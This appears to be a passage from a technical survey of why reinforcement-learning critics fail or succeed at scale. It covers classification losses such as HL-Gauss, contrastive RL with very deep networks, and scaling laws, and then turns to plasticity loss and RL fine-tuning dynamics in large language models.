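Most critics learn by regression. The network outputs one number, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and a TD target. SimbaV2 and BRC use a classification loss instead, and some other agents don't use TD targets. If the same large network fails under one objective and succeeds under another, its size can't be the only cause of the failure.

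### Turning a value into a class

An image classifier gives every class a probability. To treat values in the same way, researchers place bins at regular intervals across the range of possible values. The critic outputs one number per bin, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted value is the weighted average

Q(s, a) = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + pₘzₘ

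where the zs are the values of the bins and the ps their probabilities.

The TD target is still a single number, so it has to become a set of probabilities too. Rounding it to the nearest bin would add an error to every target, and bootstrapping would compound these errors. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, compared two better methods. The first, two-hot encoding, divides the target between the bins on either side of it:

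weight on lower bin = (upper bin − target) / (upper bin − lower bin)

For a target of 10.9 between bins at 10 and 12, the lower bin gets a weight of (12 − 10.9) / 2 = 0.55 and the upper bin gets 0.45. The weighted average is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 12 = 10.9, so the two weights preserve the target exactly.

The second method, HL-Gauss, centres a bell curve on the target and gives each bin the area of the curve that lies within it. With the study's usual setting, the curve's standard deviation is 0.75 times the distance between bins, or 1.5 in this example:

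| Bin | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

Two-hot encoding treats probability on the bin at 8 as just as wrong as probability on a bin at 30, while HL-Gauss accounts for 8 being closer to the target.

The critic then minimises the cross-entropy between the target probabilities q and its own probabilities p:

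loss = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + … + qₘ log pₘ)

C51 also uses this loss, but its target probabilities describe how the return itself varies from one attempt to the next.

### What a large error does to the gradient

The gradient of the squared error with respect to the prediction Q is 2(Q − y), where y is the target, so its magnitude grows with the error. If the critic predicts 10, a target of 12 gives a gradient of −4 and a target of 110 gives −200.

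With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each logit is pᵢ − qᵢ, the predicted probability of that bin minus its target probability. Suppose the critic puts all its probability on the bin at 10, and the two-hot target puts all of its probability on the bin at 12. The gradient is then 1 for the bin at 10, −1 for the bin at 12 and 0 for the rest. If the target were 110 instead, the gradient would be the same size, but the −1 would be for the bin at 110. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) prove in *XQC* that the length of this gradient never exceeds √2.

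The limit applies only to the logits, because the gradients of the weights also depend on the rest of the network. The bins also have to cover every value the agent will encounter, so many agents rescale their rewards to fit a fixed range.

Cross-entropy also seems to reduce the sudden jumps in gradient size that Adam handles badly. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that HL-Gauss had a higher and more variable loss than squared error, but smaller and steadier gradients. Palenicek and colleagues kept the weights at a fixed length and found that the critic's gradients and effective learning rate still grew about tenfold during training with squared error, but stayed almost constant with cross-entropy. Across 55 control tasks, switching their agent back to squared error clearly lowered its performance, though replacing batch normalisation with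 layer normalisation lowered it more.

*Start Classifying* (2026), a study of critics for language models, points out another difference. A regression critic has one output weight vector, so the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the features always lies along that vector. A classification critic has a weight vector for each bin, so an example can change the features in more varied ways. This might help against feature collapse, although the regression critic's weight vector also changes during training.

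### Does classification help larger networks more?

Farebrother and colleagues first trained DQN at its normal size on 60 Atari games. HL-Gauss did best, followed by C51 and then squared error. Two-hot encoding did worse than squared error, so switching to classification is not enough to improve scores. HL-Gauss scored higher than squared error in about three quarters of the games, and at least 10% higher in half of them.

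In one test of larger networks, an agent learned 63 variants of the game Asteroids at the same time, using networks of up to 44 million parameters. Beyond 18 layers, performance fell significantly with squared error but rose slightly with HL-Gauss. In another test, a single network learned 40 Atari games from recorded play. Performance with squared error levelled off after 34 layers, while performance with HL-Gauss kept improving up to the largest network, which had 80 million parameters. This second test had only one run per network size.

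The researchers varied the number of experts in a soft mixture of experts on 20 separate Atari games. HL-Gauss scored about 30% higher than squared error regardless of how many experts there were, so it didn't make extra experts more useful. They also report large gains from HL-Gauss for transformers that play the word game Wordle or control a simulated robot arm. Those tests compared the losses at only one network size, so they provide little evidence about scaling.

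### When squared error does as well

Classification bounds the critic's predictions, which could prevent runaway values. To test whether this explained its success, Farebrother and colleagues gave a critic the same softmax output but trained it with squared error. This critic did no better than an ordinary one, so the cross-entropy loss itself must matter.

Part of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error comes from handling noise. In the Atari experiments, the environment normally repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time, regardless of what the agent chooses. When the researchers turned this off, the two methods performed about equally well.

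Another part of HL-Gauss's advantage comes from handling a changing policy. The usual target uses the action with the highest predicted value. For agents that learned from recorded games, the researchers instead used the next recorded action, so the critic evaluated a fixed policy. Most of the advantage then disappeared. These targets still involve bootstrapping, so squared error seems to cope with it reasonably well when the policy stays the same.

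In the most direct test of plasticity, a network learned to predict random-looking numbers from CIFAR-10 images. A constant added to these numbers rose from 0 to 32 in five stages of 5,000 updates each. As in the earlier experiments on targets with a large mean, the network trained with squared error fit each new set of targets more slowly. Networks trained with either classification loss reached about the same error at every stage. This is good evidence that the loss affects plasticity, but the researchers chose bins in advance that covered the targets in all five stages, and in reinforcement learning the range of values may not be known in advance.

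### One critic for many tasks

Training one critic on many tasks usually makes the problem with squared error worse, because tasks with larger rewards produce larger errors and dominate the updates. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) introduced BRC in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*. BRC addresses this problem by using a classification loss and dividing each task's rewards by the highest return so far. It also gives the critic a short learned vector that identifies the task. They tested BRC on 283 tasks, in groups of up to 85.

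Critics trained on a single task stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, while critics shared across tasks still improved beyond 250 million. On a set of 80 tasks with 12 different robot bodies, a critic with a billion parameters needed the least data of the four sizes tested. Gradients from different tasks also conflicted less in larger networks. BRC trains these critics on TD targets throughout, so bootstrapping does not rule out very large critics.

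This success came mainly from the larger, regularised network rather than the loss. Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of BRC's three components on nine humanoid tasks and averaged what each one added. The network accounted for about 62% of the improvement, and the loss and task vectors accounted for the rest. BRO's network also improved with size when they trained it with squared error, though it scored lower. SAC's ordinary network got worse as it grew, even with data from many tasks.

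More data per update probably helped too. With 20 tasks, BRC made a twentieth as many updates per transition as a single-task agent, using batches four times as large. It therefore trained on each transition about a fifth as often, which should reduce the harm from heavy reuse.

### A thousand layers without TD targets

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) changed the objective more radically in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. Their agents learn to reach goals, such as a place in a maze, using contrastive RL. One part of the critic turns a state and action into a vector, and another turns a goal into a vector of the same length. The closer the two vectors are, the higher the critic's score f, and the actor learns to choose actions with high scores.

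For each state and action in a training batch, the agent also takes a state that it reached later in the same trajectory. The critic has to pick out this state from the later states of all the other examples:

loss = −log(e^f(own later state) / sum of e^f over all later states in the batch)

Suppose the critic scores three candidates, giving −1 to the correct one and −3 and −4 to the others. It then assigns the correct one a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If all three scores were equal, the loss would be 1.10. This is a classification loss whose targets depend only on what the agent did, not on the critic's own predictions. The data still change as the policy improves.

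The networks used residual blocks of four dense layers, with layer normalisation and the Swish activation function, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Removing the normalisation or replacing Swish with ReLU made deep networks perform much worse. The agents collected experience from 512 environments in parallel and made one update for every 40 steps.

Performance improved on all ten tasks when Wang and colleagues increased the depth of both actor and critic from 4 to 64 layers. These scores count how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal:

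| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The gains often came suddenly at a certain depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. On Humanoid U-Maze, performance kept rising up to 1,024 layers. The researchers had to limit the actor to 512 layers, however, because its loss exploded at the start of training. A run took about 134 hours with 1,024 layers and 3 hours with 4.

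Depth also helped more than width, the opposite of what most studies of TD-based agents have found. On all three tasks in this comparison, an agent with 8 layers of 256 units beat one with 4 layers of 2,048.

### Where depth did not help

Wang and colleagues also made three TD-based agents deeper: SAC, and versions of SAC and TD3 that learn from failed attempts by treating a state they reached as the goal. None benefited from more than 4 layers, and some got worse. This suggests that TD targets are the obstacle, but contrastive RL also uses a different loss. SAC did as well as the deep contrastive agents on two of the humanoid mazes, so extra depth was not the only way to solve them.

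Deeper networks can fail to improve performance even without bootstrapping. When contrastive agents learned from fixed datasets, increasing the depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered performance on two of three tasks and raised it slightly on the third. Greater depth also did not improve behaviour cloning in a large maze.

One reason may be that a deep network needs varied experience. In another experiment, one network collected all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and explored less. Some of the benefit of depth in online training therefore comes from the better data that a deep agent collects.

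### TD and observed returns side by side

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares how well agents stitch when they learn from TD targets and when they use Monte Carlo methods, which learn from what actually happened later in the trajectory. Stitching is the ability to combine parts of different trajectories to solve a task the agent has never completed as a whole. Researchers usually regard it as a strength of TD learning, because bootstrapping can carry value from one trajectory to another.

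In the main experiment, an agent moved boxes to target positions on a 5 × 5 grid. One of the three boxes was already in place during training, but the agent had to move all three during testing. The researchers tried DQN and a goal-reaching method called C-learning, each in a TD and a Monte Carlo version, as well as contrastive RL. They compared a critic with two layers of 256 units to a residual network with eight layers of 1,024 units.

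The larger critic improved test performance for both TD and Monte Carlo agents. It helped most with contrastive RL, Monte Carlo DQN and the TD version of C-learning, so the use of TD targets did not determine which agents benefited most. The size of the critic mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo.

TD learning kept an advantage in a harder kind of stitching. Agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid, then had to move them diagonally. With one box, DQN with TD targets was almost perfect, while the Monte Carlo agents did much worse than in training. With four boxes, DQN also failed every test.

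This is the closest comparison of the two kinds of target, but Bortkiewicz and colleagues used a simple world with six actions and no separate actor. The larger critic also had a different design, so its size may not explain the whole improvement.

### Power laws in self-play and single-agent learning

Some agents scale predictably without a new loss. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents, which combine a network with a search through possible moves, to play Connect Four and Pentago against themselves. Playing strength γ followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

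γ ∝ N^α

An agent's chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths. If α were 1, strength would be proportional to parameter count, and an agent with ten times as many parameters as its opponent would win 10/11, or 91%, of their games. Strength also followed a power law in computation, with similar exponents in the two games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found full or partial power laws in Oware and Checkers as well.

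AlphaZero's value network usually learns with squared error, but its target is the final result of the game. Its policy learns to match the moves the search preferred. Both targets change as the agent improves, but neither is a TD target, and the search corrects some of the network's mistakes before the network learns from them. These results therefore don't show that an agent like SAC should scale.

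Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied agents closer to the ones in this field, using PPO and a related method on ProcGen games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a digit-labelling task. Game scores rise unevenly, so they measured an agent by the least computation that a network of any size would need to match its score. This "intrinsic performance" I followed

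I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of environment steps and the other symbols are fitted constants. It follows that the best network size grows as a power of the computing budget. The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 on ProcGen and about 0.76 on Dota 2. With an exponent of 0.5, a budget 100 times as large calls for a network ten times as large.

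*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* found exponents for another on-policy agent, A2C, of 0.44 on the ProcGen game StarPilot and 0.43 on the survival game Craftax. It also used small runs to choose the settings for a run with 100 times as much computation. The resulting agent reached 54.0% of the maximum on Craftax, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, though it used 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

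Larger networks did not perform best at every compute budget. In one stretch of training on Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one, then fell behind again. The researchers suggest that the agent could reuse its existing capacity during this stretch because it was giving up fighting in order to enter a dungeon, and that the smaller network benefited from seeing more data for the same computation. A larger network can therefore do worse for a while because of what the agent is learning.

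PPO and A2C use critics that bootstrap to some extent, but they learn mostly from fresh data. Hilton and colleagues used each transition in Dota 2 only once and adjusted the learning rate to network size. Many of the failures with SAC and DQN came from agents that reused old data heavily and kept settings chosen for small networks.

### How much does the objective explain?

The objective explains part of the failure of scale, but no single feature of it separates the successes from the failures:

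| Agent | TD targets | Value loss | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, goal-reaching tasks | Yes | Squared error | No gain from depth |
| BRO's network, many tasks | Yes | Squared error | Improves |
| BRC, many tasks | Yes | Classification | Improves up to a billion parameters |
| Contrastive RL, new data | No | Classification | Improves with depth |
| Contrastive RL, fixed data | No | Classification | Worse on two of three tasks |
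| AlphaZero | No | Squared error | Improves as a power law |

A classification loss helps most when targets are noisy or the policy keeps changing, and the CIFAR-10 test suggests that it helps partly by preserving plasticity. However, well-regularised networks trained with squared error can also benefit from size. Removing TD targets has brought the largest gains from depth, but it may not be necessary, since Creus Castanyer and colleagues stopped deep PQN networks from collapsing without changing their TD targets.

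None of these studies trained the same large critic on the same data with both kinds of target and then measured how well it could learn something new, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of avoiding TD targets comes from preserved plasticity and how much from more accurate values.

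## Do large language models lose plasticity too?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of stored text. Developers then adapt it to particular uses, often with reinforcement learning. The targets in the first stage are the actual next tokens, so training involves no bootstrapping or changing policy. Even so, small language models learn new things more slowly after they have trained for long enough. In larger models, researchers have more often found forgetting and unstable training, which are easy to mistake for lost plasticity.

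### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a vector). The models trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then returned to English. Each language's turn is one task, and eight tasks make a cycle.

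After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and discarded it afterwards. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve on unseen Vietnamese text, which is smaller when the model learns faster. Vietnamese is not closely related to any of the eight training languages, so most of the material was new. The researchers also reset the optimiser before each task, so outdated running averages in Adam could not explain a slowdown.

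At first, the larger models became better at learning Vietnamese because knowledge of other languages helped. Eventually, every model became worse at it. The two smallest started to decline after the first cycle, and the largest after nearly 15.

These effects are small. At its best, the 314-million-parameter model did just over 1.5% better than after its first cycle, and the 53-million-parameter model did 0.5% better. The language just before the test could matter as much. For the 27-million-parameter model, the area was about 2% larger after Japanese than after English. To locate the turning point more precisely, the researchers added tests only after Chinese and German, which help with Vietnamese about as much as Russian does. They then averaged neighbouring results and took the lowest point of the smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss.

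The onset is therefore the point where the damage starts to outweigh the benefit of knowing more languages, and the damage itself may begin earlier. Larger models benefited more from the other languages, which could delay their onset even if they lost plasticity as fast as smaller ones. The main results compare each model with itself after one cycle, so a model past its onset might still learn Vietnamese better than a fresh network.

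### How onset changes with size

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the eight onsets:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of non-embedding parameters and T is the number of tasks before the onset. Doubling P multiplies T by 2^0.8269, or about 1.8. For a model with one billion parameters, the law predicts an onset after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

Since each task has 5 billion tokens, the number of tokens per parameter at onset is

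5 × 10⁹ × T / P ≈ 65,000 × P^(−0.173)

This falls by about a third for every tenfold increase in size. A larger model can train on more text before its onset, but on less text for each of its parameters. The last two rows of the table are predictions from the fitted law:

| Parameters | Onset (tasks) | Tokens at onset (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 | 6,100 |
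| 12 million | 6 | 30 | 2,500 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 | 2,900 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 | 2,300 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 | 5,000 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 | 3,200 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 | 2,900 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 | 1,900 |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9,000 | 1,300 |

The measured values do not fall steadily. The exponent of 0.8269 has a standard error of 0.1027, so it is less than two standard errors from 1, which would mean a constant number of tokens per parameter. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law, although it predicts points left out of the fit much less accurately. The evidence that larger models gain less from each added parameter is therefore weak.

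Extrapolation makes these predictions less certain. Changing the exponent by two standard errors either way moves the predicted onset for one billion parameters to about 0.9 or 3.5 trillion tokens. The range is wider at seven billion parameters, which is more than 20 times the size of the largest model tested. The larger models also had lower learning rates, from 0.003 for the smallest to 0.001 for the largest. In Dohare and colleagues' early experiments, a low learning rate delayed the decline, so the later onset in larger models may not be due to size alone.

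### Decline without a change of task

To test whether plasticity loss requires switching between languages, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models also eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, and the smallest again declined before the largest.

After 475 billion tokens of mixed text, the 27-million-parameter model did worse than it had in its first test. With alternating languages, this happened after 320 billion tokens. The difference does not show that mixing slows the loss of plasticity, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens of mixed text but after 40 billion tokens of alternating languages.

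None of the usual warning signs consistently tracked the decline. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight size fell for 12 cycles after learning began to worsen. In the 53-million-parameter model, it rose while learning was still improving. More than 95% of the units in one layer of that model became dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse without a further rise in dormancy.

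The researchers also examined the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each earlier token gets. Some heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the text, while others came to focus on very few tokens. The share of heads with evenly spread attention rose before the onset in the 106-million-parameter model, but only afterwards in the 12-million-parameter model.

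*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) provides stronger evidence that attention matters. It describes an experiment that reset weights in Pythia-70M, a small language model that had already trained for a long time. Resetting the weights that determine where attention goes restored learning in all six runs, while resetting those that determine what information attention passes on had no effect in any run.

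Feature rank can also be misleading, because a damaged network can have a high rank. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model on the same eight examples. Its loss on other text ended up 75% higher than a healthy model's, yet its effective rank was almost twice as high. The experiment measured damage to existing abilities rather than loss of plasticity.

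### Overtrained models that are harder to fine-tune

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, had already found harm from long training in a larger model. They fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. A copy saved after 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks than one saved after 2.3 trillion. Before fine-tuning, the later copy had performed better. They found no such effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

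Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues consider these results consistent with their law, which predicts that plasticity loss begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and at 9 trillion for one with seven billion. But the two studies measure different things, since much of what Springer and colleagues found was forgetting, in which fine-tuning damaged abilities the model already had. They also fine-tuned smaller models that they had trained themselves, using the best learning rate for each task. In these models, longer pretraining worsened results on the new task in only two of six cases, but raised the loss on the original kind of text in four.

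They explained this by "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the same change to the weights does more harm after longer pretraining. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, relate this harm to the curvature of the loss:

rise in the original loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

If the curvature doubles, moving the weights by the same distance does twice as much harm.

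Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the higher curvature to developers lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In the model SmolLM3, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues describe almost the opposite of lost plasticity. They call overtrained models more plastic because these models take up new features more readily and lose old ones.

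The timing in SmolLM3 is a correlation, and a falling learning rate may not be the whole cause. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their own small models, and those pretrained for longer were still more sensitive. The Vietnamese experiments kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up in each task, so the decline there must have another cause.

Watts and colleagues provide better evidence that sharpness causes forgetting, because they used sharpness-aware minimisation to reduce sharpness during pretraining. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code, this cut forgetting by 80% at the same fine-tuning loss. In OLMo-2-1B, applying the method for only the last 50 billion tokens cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

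Weight decay during pretraining also affects later learning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 4 billion parameters and got the best results after fine-tuning when weight decay was above the usual 0.1. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss but 0.3 gave the best reasoning after fine-tuning. These scores also depend on what each model knew before fine-tuning, so they don't measure plasticity alone. The Vietnamese experiments used a weight decay of 0.1, and a higher value might have delayed the onset.

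### How reinforcement learning works on a language model

In the most common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a pretrained model writes several answers to the same problem. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average for the group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. It uses no critic or TD target. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

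Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the success rate R of such training follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 0.3, A is 0.6, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the success rate is 0.45 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.525 after 30,000 and 0.57 after 90,000.

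Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, had a much higher performance ceiling and surpassed the smaller model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning computation.

### When a plateau is not lost plasticity

With a curve of this shape, progress slows even in a healthy run. The ceiling also depends on the training method. In one comparison, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so the lower plateau was not a limit on what the network could learn.

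A run can also stall because the model's answers become too similar. Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are, and a sharp fall is called entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 updates and the model began to write only about four tokens per answer. It had been solving almost none of its tasks, so nearly all the advantages were zero. The run failed because it lacked a useful training signal, and even a fully plastic network can't learn without one.

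Researchers can often change entropy through the choice of training data:

- *UloRL* (2025) reports that entropy rose when training left out tokens in correct answers that the model already predicted with high confidence.
- *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes a method that rejects some of the sampled answers to keep entropy on a chosen path. Models trained this way kept improving without the usual plateau.

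But low entropy and poor performance do not always go together. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relationship varied greatly between tasks.

Some stalled runs recover without having their weights reset. During a long run in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), programming scores dropped sharply while others levelled off. Resetting the optimiser and the reference policy, an earlier copy of the model that training keeps it close to, fixed the problem. The model could improve again with the same weights, so they had not lost the ability to learn.

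A model can also become unable to solve some problems while it improves on others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes this to interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes correct answers to another less likely.

### Direct tests after reinforcement learning

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, came closest to a direct test of plasticity. They used reinforcement learning to train 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics or physics. They then trained each one on HoVer-hard, a fact-checking task, and compared it with a model without the earlier training.

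After training on mathematics, the model's accuracy on the new task, fact-checking, fell to about 0% within 40 updates and stayed there for the rest of the 400-update test. After training on physics, it reached 19.9%. The researchers also tested a method that puts some of what the model learns into its written instructions, so that its weights change less. With this method, a model trained on mathematics learned fact-checking almost as well as one without the earlier training, and a model trained on physics reached 24.2%.

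In another experiment, a model trained first on fact-checking, then on predicting the output of computer code, and then on physics, with 200 updates for each. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its accuracy on the code task rose only from 18.5% to 21.1%. When the same kind of training started directly from the original model, the fitted accuracy ceiling on the code task was 43.0%, although that run was longer.

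These results show that earlier reinforcement learning can make later reinforcement learning fail, but they don't show that the network itself has lost plasticity. A model that never answers correctly gets no useful gradient, even if its weights could still learn well. Training the same models on written solutions to the new task would help distinguish a loss of plasticity from the lack of a useful gradient.

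As in smaller agents, it is hard to tell whether resets help by restoring plasticity. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that models trained too long on example answers respond poorly to reinforcement learning. Its remedy is to blend their weights with those of the original model and return selected units completely to their original values. The models then learn better, but their answers also become more varied, which itself helps them find rewards.

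Heavy reuse of data produces more familiar symptoms. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models repeatedly on the same human preferences between answers. Dormant units built up, and the weights kept moving further from their starting values. Periodic resets limited both effects.

### Why does scale seem to work here?

Language models differ from agents trained from scratch in several ways that could help larger networks. They start from pretrained weights, and the usual method has no critic. This removes the part that was hardest to enlarge in the experiments of Ma and colleagues. The longest run had 7,400 updates, whereas an ordinary SAC run can have a million. The model also learns from large batches of recent answers instead of a buffer of old experience. Researchers have tested some of these differences, but not whether they explain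 the benefit of size:

| Difference | What researchers have tested | Compared across model sizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Pretrained against random weights in a small image task | No |
| No bootstrapped critic | No comparison with a critic in these studies | No |
| Fewer updates | Longer runs, but not as a reason for the benefit of size | No |
| Recent answers | Two ways of collecting them had similar ceilings but different speeds | No |
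| Large batches | Larger batches raised the ceiling | No |

The image test in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pretrained weights can also hold a model back. The researchers pretrained networks on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the networks took to learn the rare digits. In language models, they found that reinforcement learning changed the features very little and improved performance mostly on problems that were already easy.

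Limiting training to a small number of updates does not guarantee that a model keeps its plasticity either, since Tiwari and colleagues' models stopped learning new tasks after a few hundred. The benefit of size is also uncertain, because the two models that Khatri and colleagues compared differ in design and pretraining as well as size. A model that knows more at the start may gain more from reinforcement learning whatever its size.
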